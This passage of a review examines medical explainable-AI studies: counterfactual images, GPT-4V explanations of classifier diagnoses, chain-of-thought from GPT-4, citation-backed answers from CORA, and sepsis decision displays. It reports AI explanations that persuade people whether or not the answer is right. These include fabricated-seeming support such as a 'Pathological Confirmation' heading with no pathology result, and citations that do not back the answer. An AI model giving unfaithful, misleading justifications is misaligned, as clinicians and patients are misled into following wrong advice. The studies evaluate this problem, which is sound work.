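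The generative model can also mislead people because its images may look convincing without accurately showing what the classifier uses. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025), experts could hardly tell the generated images from real ones. But a generator that has learned that two findings usually occur together may add both, even if the classifier uses only one. DeGrave and colleagues modified their generator to discourage irrelevant changes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes replacing the generator with a method that transfers the evidence the classifier already uses for positive predictions. It is not yet known whether this helps clinicians.

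An audit can combine thousands of pairs, but a clinician with one patient has only that patient's counterfactual. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a test of this situation in which two radiologists looked at 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong. They saw each prediction once with heatmaps and once with a short video in which the feature behind the prediction gradually disappeared, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. With the videos, confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points. Confidence in incorrect ones should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04, which was not a significant change. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), which introduced the method, describes this result as raising concerns about overconfidence.

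Some videos did expose errors. In one type of case, the classifier mistook a port (a device implanted under the skin for giving drugs) for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the error obvious.

One radiologist also suspected that the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat them. Such a prediction can be correct but useless, because someone has already made the diagnosis. The study treated high confidence in every correct prediction as ideal, so a radiologist who noticed the tube and reported less confidence in the prediction would have made the explanation look worse.

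## Explanations written in clinical language

Clinicians have to put a heatmap, a chart or a set of similar cases into words themselves, but a written explanation does this for them. For the patient with the rising heart rate, it might read, "The heart rate has climbed steadily since the operation, which may be a sign of bleeding." A nurse can understand that without special training and check it at the bedside. But the model had only a slope of 6.7 and no information about bleeding, so whoever wrote the sentence added the possible link to bleeding from general medical knowledge. The sentence matches the way a clinician thinks, but it would sound just as plausible if the model had relied on something else.

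People seem to like explanations in prose. Rago and colleagues, whose paper on cancer risk scores came up earlier, also ran experiments with members of the public and medical students. They compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which records how the prediction changes when one input is missing. Participants said they understood and trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more. But when the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 kept its advantage only when its explanation was in text and SHAP's was in a chart. The participants apparently preferred text, whichever method had produced it.

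Language models can produce clinical prose, but a common worry is that they reach decisions by methods quite unlike a clinician's. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) responded to this worry in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, and found they could prompt GPT-4 to mimic clinicians' reasoning. Mimicry doesn't settle the worry, because a model that reasoned differently could still produce the same text.

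### Where the words come from

Developers can train a model to output the findings it has detected, such as "irregular border", along with its diagnosis. They can also give a language model the SHAP values for a prediction and have it write them up, or give it the image and the diagnosis and ask for reasons. Readers can judge how closely the text depends on the original model by considering whether it would change if the model had reached the same answer for a different reason.

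| How developers produce the text | Would the text change if the model had a different reason for the same answer? |
|---|---|
| The model outputs its own findings | Yes, if it calculates the diagnosis only from those findings |
| A language model writes up SHAP values | The listed contributions would, but any medical interpretation might not |
| A language model justifies another model's answer | No |

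Suppose two classifiers label the same mole malignant, one because its edge is ragged and the other because the photograph is too pink, a fault like the one DeGrave and colleagues found in a smartphone app. A language model given only the photograph and the word "melanoma" will write about the ragged edge in both cases, so its explanation will match the first classifier's reason only by chance.

Such text can still be useful. A ragged edge mentioned in the text is evidence about the mole, and a dermatologist can weigh it as they would a colleague's remark. But the text cannot help the dermatologist work out whether the classifier has made a mistake, which is what a clinician most needs to know after a surprising prediction.

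Clinical language can also be persuasive. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) describes an early test in which a language model explained the connection between patients' complaints and diagnoses made by doctors or another model. The explanations significantly increased three experienced doctors' agreement with the diagnoses, even though the evaluation found potential errors in 5% to 30% of the language model's output.

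### A melanoma system trained on dermatologists' explanations

The best-known medical system that outputs its own findings is an AI for telling melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles), introduced in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024). It is a concept bottleneck model trained on images on which dermatologists had marked and named the characteristics behind their diagnoses. For a new image, it gives a diagnosis and names and marks the characteristics it has detected. Its explanations agreed closely with dermatologists' own, and dermatologists reported more confidence in their diagnoses and more trust in the system than with an AI that gave no explanation.

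Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, went on to measure accuracy and track where dermatologists looked. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images twice, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% when the explanation was added.

The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.013) but amounted to less than half an image in 16. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The explanations always came in the second round, so seeing the images again could account for some of the gain. Eye-tracking showed that the dermatologists' gaze stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI or when a lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort.

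The explanations in this study may also have been less faithful than those of a strict bottleneck model. The original classifier learned only from annotated images, which limited how well it diagnosed new ones, so Chanda and colleagues added an output layer that also learned from unannotated images. This improved the diagnoses, but a separate diagnosis output can use information that the named characteristics leave out. The system could then give a correct diagnosis and list findings that are present, even if it did not base the diagnosis on those findings.

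Developers understandably accept this. With the extra layer, the system achieved a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its internal test images, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from elsewhere, the two were about equal (76.9% and 77.1%).

### SHAP values with a clinical interpretation

For predictions from records or signals, a program can write sentences from the SHAP values. If the slope of the heart rate contributed 16 percentage points to a patient's risk and age contributed 8, the program can correctly write "The rising heart rate raised the predicted risk more than the patient's age did." The sentence "The rising heart rate suggests bleeding" is more useful to a nurse, but the SHAP values don't support it. A reader who sees both sentences in one fluent paragraph cannot tell where the description of the model ends and the medical interpretation begins.

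Clinicians tend to approve of explanations written in clinical language. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports a survey in which 12 cardiologists read texts that a language model had written from the SHAP values for normal and abnormal heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the texts increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, though the survey collected only opinions.

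*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports a trial that also measured decisions. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's recommendation, which came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. The trial measured acceptance by the weight of advice, as in the QCancer experiments. The trust and satisfaction scores are questionnaire totals.

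| | Result alone | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The clinicians moved about halfway towards a bare recommendation and almost three quarters of the way towards one with a clinical interpretation. They did not find the fullest display any more complex than the bare recommendation. The weight given to the recommendation rose most among faculty members, the most senior group, from 0.34 to 0.73. In surgical departments, trust rose but acceptance did not change significantly.

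These are large effects for a change in presentation, and they suggest that the interpretation gave clinicians something SHAP values alone did not. But following a bad recommendation would have raised the acceptance score as much as following a good one. The fullest display also added information to the SHAP display, so the trial cannot show whether clinicians responded to the clinical wording or to another argument for the recommendation.

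### Plausible reasons for right and wrong answers

The largest experiments on written explanations separated correct advice from incorrect advice, and they tested the kind of text with the weakest connection to the model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported the detailed results in a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a statement from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), repeats the two headline figures for lay people, and MIT's statement repeats the main comparisons for physicians. Other figures may have changed between the preprint and the published article.

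In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus. In the other, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students had to type up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of skin diseases such as eczema and Lyme disease, which is much harder. Everyone judged 12 photographs. The AI was correct on 10 of the 12 for each lay person, and on an average of about 9.5 for the physicians.

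Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of eight groups. Every group saw the AI's prediction with a confidence level, and some also saw one of three additions: a heatmap, three similar images or a written explanation. Half of the groups answered alone before seeing the prediction. The rest saw it from the start and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, wrote explanations for diagnoses made by separate classifiers. Its prompt included the photograph, the classifier's diagnosis (whether right or wrong), and an instruction to "explain to a lay person the reason for this diagnosis". The version for physicians requested an explanation suited to a medical reader. GPT-4V was also instructed to list only criteria it was certain of and to write nothing else, so the instructions did not allow it to say that the diagnosis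 looked wrong.

The lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

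The four displays rank in the same order in every column. The more a display helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong, and the loss was always 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. This pattern is expected if explanations affect only how often people follow the AI, not how well they tell good predictions from bad ones.

Text performed best overall because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, text would leave them worse off than no AI when the AI was right less than about 61% of the time (21.1 ÷ 34.5). Even with the accurate AI, nearly all of the improvement was in recognising harmless nevi. Accuracy hardly changed on melanomas, which are more dangerous to get wrong.

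The difference between text and the bare prediction is less certain than it appears in the table. Neither the extra gain when the AI was right nor the extra loss when it was wrong was statistically significant on its own. The swing from gain to loss was about 11 points wider with text, a significant difference (p = 0.032).

The lay people were also poor judges of the text. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. Low-rated text still improved accuracy more than low-rated heatmaps or similar images did when the AI was right. High-rated text did more harm than high-rated heatmaps when the AI was wrong, so removing the low-rated explanations would not have solved the problem.

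One of the misleading cases shows why. The classifier had called an unusual but benign nevus a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely cited signs that were absent, but it often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. Many harmless nevi are slightly asymmetric. A dermatologist knows how much asymmetry is suspicious, but a lay person who has just read that asymmetry is a warning sign sees it in the nevus and believes the diagnosis.

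### What the physicians did

The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI, and that share was 21.5 percentage points higher with it. The share of cases in which any of their three diagnoses was right rose by 43.5 points, which suggests that they often kept their own diagnosis first and listed the AI's below it.

Text explanations helped physicians least, raising first-choice accuracy by 17.7 points, while the bare prediction raised it by 25.8. This reverses the order for lay people, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Text did seem to help physicians recognize when to be unsure, which is valuable when deciding whether to refer a patient. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text explanations, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.08 without AI.

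Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, Xu says clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

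That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. A physician who would have been right about 11.5% of photographs has almost no accuracy to lose, so bad advice could replace one wrong answer with another without changing the score. Lay people, who were right 70% of the time on an easier question, had much more accuracy to lose. The medical students are a better comparison because they had the same task as the physicians, and they did rely on the AI more, whether its advice was right or wrong.

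The same difficulty affects the measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and had an 11.5% chance of being right each time, would have about a three-in-four chance of misjudging all of the two or three photographs the AI got wrong. The measure therefore counts many people as deferential who simply found the photographs hard. This may also explain much of why deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with. Xu and colleagues interpret that lower accuracy as a sign that the people who most need help are the most easily misled.

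Seeing the AI first made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either experiment, but it tended to increase the proportion of deferential participants. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after adjustment for age, experience and similar factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw text. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the protection expertise gives, but each of the eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points is about four people. The order effect is plausible and fits the earlier evidence on timing, but these figures add only a little support for it.

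The data were collected in 2024, and GPT-4V is now an old model. The explanations' ratings and types of error reflect GPT-4V and its prompt, which Xu and colleagues say may have encouraged a confident tone. The readers' behaviour is more likely to persist with newer models, particularly lay people's tendency to follow fluent reasons in either direction. A newer model with the same instructions would probably describe the skin more accurately, but an accurate description of a nevus's uneven shape would not make a wrong diagnosis of melanoma less convincing. Developers could make better use of a newer model by asking it whether it agrees with the classifier.

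### When a model explains its own answer

Many language models now produce both the diagnosis and the reasons for it. This removes the most obvious source of mismatch between the two, but the stated reasons may still not be faithful. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, a review that covers healthcare, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) conclude that it remains unclear whether a model's answers follow from the reasoning it gives users.

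Researchers can test this by changing a detail of the case and running the model again. Suppose a referral letter mentions that another doctor suspects melanoma, and the model diagnoses melanoma, giving the mole's border and colour as its reasons. If deleting the remark from the letter changes the diagnosis, the remark affected the diagnosis but was missing from the stated reasons. A clinician could not have discovered this from the explanation, because the border and colour may be exactly as described.

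In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw either a short standard answer from GPT-4 with its diagnosis, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation (a chain of thought). Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, 9.7 points more often than those with the list and 7.2 points more often than those with the short answer.

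Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where some of the researchers work, adds that short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence. But the accuracy of the advice also differed between the groups. Counting only the first diagnosis, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its steps, 75% when it gave the short answer and 65% when it gave a list. Radiologists who copied the diagnosis would therefore have done 5 percentage points better with the step-by-step version than with the short one. That could account for most of the 7.2-point difference. The difference was also no longer significant after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

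The study's printed example also shows that "step by step" reasoning can come after the conclusion. The patient, a 59-year-old woman, had a mass behind one eye and signs of cancer elsewhere. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye in its first sentence and then listed its reasons. A language model writes its text in order, so the reasons it listed cannot have led to the diagnosis, although the same findings might have influenced the model before it began to write. One reason was headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description gave no pathology result. It said only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. A radiologist in a hurry could easily have taken the heading to mean that a laboratory had confirmed the melanoma.

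### Citations as reasons

A language model can also cite references for its answer, which a clinician can check without knowing anything about the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called CORA. It searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, searches again if it has not found enough, and then writes an answer with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each one, they read CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own.

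Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the citations were not always the real basis for CORA's answers. Three physicians judged the sources for each of 192 questions, and for about a fifth of them the majority found no source that supported the answer. CORA still answered 66% of those questions correctly. It must have relied on something else, presumably what its language model had learned in training, so a physician who assumed those answers were based on the references would have been mistaken.

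When the physicians did find a citation supportive, they were much more likely to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong. Among those who had been wrong when CORA was right, 77% adopted its answer if they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% if they did not. Among those who had been right when CORA was wrong, 8 of 23 kept their own answer if they thought a source supported CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 if they did not.

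The last comparison rests on 48 decisions, and supportive citations were not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously, although they were instructed to judge the two separately. Even so, these physicians were working in their own specialty, and most of those who saw apparent support for a wrong answer abandoned a correct one. Unlike the primary care physicians in the photograph experiment, they were right often enough on their own for the harm from bad advice to be detectable.

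## Fitting the display to the way clinicians reason

Heatmaps, SHAP charts, similar cases and written reasons usually accompany a verdict, which the clinician then accepts or rejects. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues argue that this format suits expert decisions poorly. The advice often arrives after the clinician has formed a judgement, so it can only confirm or contradict that judgement. It also tends to be most accurate in straightforward cases, where an expert needs it least. Clinicians often complain, for example, about alerts for patients they already know are getting worse. Some researchers have therefore changed what the system offers and when, instead of trying to explain the verdict better.

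### Accepting part of a recommendation

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of sepsis treatment, shows how the usual format fails. Doctors treat low blood pressure in sepsis with intravenous fluid, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), or both. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and guidelines often can't settle how to balance the two for a particular patient. The study used the AI Clinician, a well-known model that sorts patients' conditions into 750 states. For each state, the model estimates from past records which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses leads to the fewest deaths.

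Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each decided how to treat four real patients. They had no AI for the first, a text recommendation for the second, and a recommendation with a SHAP chart for the third. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation with a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each. The clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33% of the time when they didn't. Explanations hardly changed the rate of agreement, but they made the AI seem more useful, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale for the SHAP chart. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity may have contributed to this increase.

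The recordings of clinicians thinking aloud revealed more about how they used the AI. Seven clinicians ignored it in every decision, three either followed it completely or overrode it, and two always adopted at least part of its advice. The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what the researchers call negotiating. For example, they might give the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, or delay the vasopressor for a couple of hours. Across all the groups, the AI had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions for which it was available.

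Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of these behaviours to appropriate reliance, because the clinicians could override part of a plan for reasons specific to the patient. Negotiation does seem like good reasoning, but its effect on patients is unknown. The model estimated the value of fluid and vasopressor together, so following its recommendation for only one of them may be better or worse than following both.

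Some of the resistance came from a semantic gap in the recommendations themselves. The model's dose levels came from dividing past doses into equal-sized groups, and its third level of fluid was 75 millilitres over four hours. One clinician said this was "like sprinkling water on her". Clinicians also wanted to check a risky treatment after an hour or two, but the model made only one recommendation every four hours. Eleven said they would next examine the patient, for instance by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help, but the model had no access to the results of such tests.

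### Cues from 100 similar patients

In the 2026 framework, a recommendation is only one of many things a display can offer. A reasoning cue is a single piece of information from an AI system that can influence a clinician's thinking on its own. Clinicians don't have to accept or reject it, and it is useful if it moves them towards a decision, even one the model would not have recommended.

Sivaraman and colleagues built eight cues for sepsis from one model. They trained a neural network on the intensive-care records of half of a set of 30,398 patients. The network learned to restore deliberately damaged versions of each record, which gave it an embedding of a patient's condition at each four-hour step. For a new patient, the software finds the 100 nearest neighbours in this embedding and summarises what they had in common, how doctors treated them and what happened to them. The table gives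 an example of each cue for an invented patient.

| Cue | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Consistent features | "Low blood pressure", which nearly all the neighbours share |
| Unusual features | "History of heart-valve disease", which few of them share |
| Risk score | "31% risk of death", because 31 of the 100 died |
| Difference in risk between plans | "Lower risk with diuretics", because 3 of the 30 who received them died, compared with 28 of the other 70 |
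| How common a plan is | "30% received diuretics" |
| Consensus among clinicians | "Most clinicians gave no vasopressor", because 65 of the 100 received none |
| Mention of a plan | "Diuretics" (drugs that remove fluid) listed as an option |
| Recommended plan | "Give diuretics", because the risk was lower |

These are counts of real patients, so a clinician can understand them without learning what a SHAP value is. Participants asked for evidence of this kind, and one called it "true data". But the selection of similar patients still depends on the network's measure of similarity, which may not reflect the resemblances that matter to a doctor. The difference in risk is also not a treatment effect. Doctors tend to give diuretics later in the illness, when blood pressure has often recovered, so the 30 patients in the example might have been more likely to survive whatever their doctors did.

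### What doctors did with the cues

Before testing the cues, the researchers joined six intensive-care teams at four hospitals on their morning rounds. Guidelines and hospital rules largely settled the first steps, such as giving antibiotics as soon as anyone suspected sepsis, and the clinicians saw little use for AI there. They differed much more in how much fluid they gave and how they withdrew treatments as a patient improved. One described a specialised unit as "an evidence-free zone". When clinicians were unsure, they often gave a small dose and watched the response instead of trying to predict it.

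The main study involved 25 fellows, doctors who have finished their general specialist training and are beginning to make intensive-care decisions independently. Each fellow thought aloud while planning treatment for four complicated sepsis patients. They saw some combination of cues for three of the patients and had no AI for the other.

Mentioning a plan could prompt doctors to consider it. Every display for one patient, a man in his 70s whose need for oxygen was rising, mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered starting diuretics and nine started them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered it. A designer who lists an option "for completeness" may therefore influence treatment.

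The unusual-features cue helped doctors resolve conflicting evidence about one patient and reach a firm decision that contradicted the model. It flagged her history of heart-valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluid, but according to her case notes a recent scan had found none. Four of the five doctors who saw the cue looked for further signs, concluded that her heart could cope and planned to give more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre, and the model's figures favoured giving her no fluid. The study can't show whether the four doctors' decision was better.

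Other cues made doctors question their plans. One doctor proposed stopping fluids and giving diuretics, saw how rare this was, and said that "pretty much nobody did that" before looking for another approach. Seeing a consensus could influence doctors just as strongly. For a woman in her 80s, every doctor who saw that most clinicians had avoided vasopressors chose to give fluid. The doctors who had treated her gave diuretics, which remove fluid. Her doctors may have been wrong, but the example shows how a display of common practice could steer doctors away from a sound decision about an unusual patient.

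Explicit recommendations had less effect than one might expect. All six doctors who saw the advice to withdraw one patient's second vasopressor accepted it, but most doctors in the other groups also thought of withdrawing it. Doctors seldom accepted a recommendation that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after finding a new reason for it. One doctor was surprised that stopping both fluid and vasopressors appeared to give the best outcome, then realised that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure. The doctor gave some fluid anyway but planned to stop treatment if the patient improved. The surprising prediction was somewhat useful without an explanation because the doctor knew enough to think of a possible explanation, although nobody could check it.

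The consistent-features cue had no observed influence. Doctors apparently gained nothing from learning that a patient was typical in ways they could already see. This is a problem for feature attributions, which often rank such findings highest.

The numbers behind each pattern are small. Every display combined several cues, so the effects of individual cues are hard to separate. The researchers did not measure decision quality. They chose the four patients for their complexity, but many of the doctors considered the cases routine, and doctors who see only one reasonable plan have little use for help comparing plans.

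### A copilot for kidney disease and pregnancy

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a system that already runs in several Chinese hospitals. It predicts whether patients on long-term dialysis will die within a year, and whether women pregnant with more than one baby will give birth early. AICare charts the predicted risk from visit to visit. Clinicians can click on a factor such as albumin, a blood protein, to add its history to the chart and see whether it changed along with the risk. A language model writes a short summary with suggestions, and another screen compares the patient with others.

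Sixteen participants, ranging from medical students to chief physicians, each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary table of the same records. Some results cover only some of the participants.

| | Participants | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy, senior | 5 | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, junior | 3 | 73.3% | 60.0% |
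| Time per case, all | 12 | 113 s | 118 s |
| Time per case, senior | 9 | 114 s | 132 s |
| Time per case, junior | 3 | 111 s | 75 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 |

Only the changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant, and the accuracy results are best ignored. The ten-point rise in accuracy amounts to 29 correct answers out of 40 instead of 25. Seniors gained six correct answers and juniors lost two. The juniors were also faster, so their loss would be worrying if it held up. But only one of the eight clinicians in the accuracy analysis meets Zhu and colleagues' definition of a junior, which is no more than five years' experience. The patient figures also conflict, because the description of the ten cases lists five deaths while the model's reported sensitivity and specificity on them imply three.

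The drop in workload is more credible, though the AI may not have caused it. AICare turned the records into interactive charts, while the comparison was a static table. Charts without any predictions might have reduced the workload just as much.

Screen recordings showed that senior clinicians checked the system more actively than juniors. They inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often and moved between the historical and current views about four times as often. One chief physician said she used AICare to check whether her reasoning fitted the data. Juniors tended to start from the overall risk curve and organise their thinking around it. The curve may give beginners a helpful structure, or they may be starting to defer to the system, and the study can't distinguish the two.

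Doctors didn't always trust AICare less when it disagreed with them. One doctor, who usually watched albumin and potassium, said that AICare's emphasis on sodium and the hormone PTH "opened up my thinking". Another saw the written summary name a digestive disease as a cause, although the record showed the patient did not have it, and said that doctors cannot trust conclusions that contradict clinical common sense. Both doctors judged the system by whether its reasons were plausible, which catches only blatant errors like the mistaken digestive disease.

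### Having the clinician answer first

When a clinician and an AI disagree, at least one of them is wrong or lacks information, so the display needs a rule for handling disagreement. One option is to require the clinician to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This preserves an independent opinion and records what the clinician expected, which the software needs to produce a contrastive explanation.

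*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that varied when 70 American doctors could consult a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 43 doctors answered first. The AI then gave its own diagnoses, summarised where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and commented on both views. The other 27 doctors could use the AI from the start. Graders scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

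The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different overall, but they scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. They were also slightly quicker, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688, and the gap widened to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

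The AI alone scored 87%, so deferring to it was a good strategy in this trial, and the results seem to favour showing its advice first. Having clinicians answer first is meant to protect them when the advice is wrong, but the trial was not designed to test that.

In the trial, doctors in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the AI together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that it didn't always do so. Agreement between the doctor and the AI means much less if the AI has drawn on the doctor's answer. Software could prevent this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has finished its own.

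Experiments on deference give this rule moderate support. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier research showing that, in one-off decisions, withholding advice or requiring people to answer first reduces deference more reliably than explanations do. But three measures of this kind failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Less deference doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to request the AI's advice or wait for it. They followed bad advice less often, but performed no better overall than people who saw the advice and its explanation immediately.

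### Showing more only when the two disagree

To save attention, a display could record the clinician's answer and show detailed evidence only if the model's answer is different. In the earlier example, the clinician was right 80% of the time and the model 85%, and they disagreed about 29 patients in 100. If the evidence for each patient takes two minutes to read, the clinician would spend 58 minutes reading it for those 29 patients, compared with 200 minutes for all 100.

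The rule's weakness is that nobody looks again when the clinician and the model make the same mistake. Clinicians would also learn to assume that agreement means the case needs no further review, as some radiologists in the field study already did. A hospital could reduce this problem by also showing the evidence for a random sample of agreements.

Support for this rule is mostly indirect. Some doctors in the sepsis study said they would want to see unusual features only after their own first assessment, or when a patient was not improving as expected. After clinicians complained that AICare's charts were cluttered, Zhu and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement, with a short summary first and details on demand.

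The type of evidence probably matters more than the amount. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For the patient with the rising heart rate, a link to the original trace makes checking the easier option, but three paragraphs on the possible causes of a fast heartbeat do not.

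### Giving evidence without a verdict

The most radical rule is to give no recommendation. Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it "evaluative AI". The clinician chooses which possibilities to examine, and the system lists the evidence for and against each. The system may also rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach of "recommend and defend". The design resembles how a pathologist compares neighbouring grades of cancer. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates the design for skin cancer diagnosis.

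The experimental evidence conflicts and comes from people doing everyday tasks. Kornowicz asked participants how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. Some participants had no help, some saw a recommendation, some saw evidence for and against, and some saw both the recommendation and the evidence. The evaluative group saw nothing at first but could click to view the evidence on either side.

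Participants earned more money for a lower Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Estimating an 80% chance that a person earns more than the median scores 0.04 if the person does and 0.64 if not. Always estimating 50% gives a score of 0.25. The evaluative group's scores were not significantly better, and participants engaged with the evidence only superficially.

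In an experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz also describes, evidence for several options improved decisions and took no extra time. Participants sorted houses into three price bands using six features, and saw some of the evidence without asking for it. The simpler task and the visible evidence may both have helped. A busy clinician would probably also ignore evidence hidden behind a button.

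Even when the verdict is hidden, a reader who is shown SHAP values can roughly recover it by comparing the total lengths of the bars on each side. And if the model is much more accurate than its users, they lose the benefit of that accuracy when its verdict is withheld. Hiding the verdict makes most sense for decisions like those in sepsis, where several plans are reasonable and nobody has shown that the one the model ranks highest is best.

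### What user studies measure

Most studies of these displays could not show which rule works best, because they did not measure how well people performed the task. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies of explanations from real AI systems. Only 23 of them measured task performance, while 33 measured understanding, about 30 measured trust, 22 measured confidence and 11 measured satisfaction.

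Only two studies covered reliance, which the review defines more narrowly than this report does, as willingness to hand control to the machine. Under "explanation power", the review lists ten more studies that recorded how far people changed their answers or agreed with the system. But like the weight of advice, those measures don't distinguish between following good advice and following bad advice.

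The methods were often weak as well. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged the sample size as a limitation. Most researchers wrote their own questionnaires, which makes results hard to compare. Studies of understanding usually asked people whether they understood, although people tend to overestimate how well they understand.

Satisfaction, trust and appropriate reliance can diverge because they have different causes. Satisfaction depends partly on how pleasant and easy a display is to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced over-reliance most in earlier research were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Trust does not always lead to reliance. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues point out that most studies test a prototype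 once, whereas reliance develops with repeated use, and that clinicians also worry about who is responsible if they follow the AI and the patient is harmed. Appropriate reliance depends on whether the prediction was right, which neither questionnaire measures.

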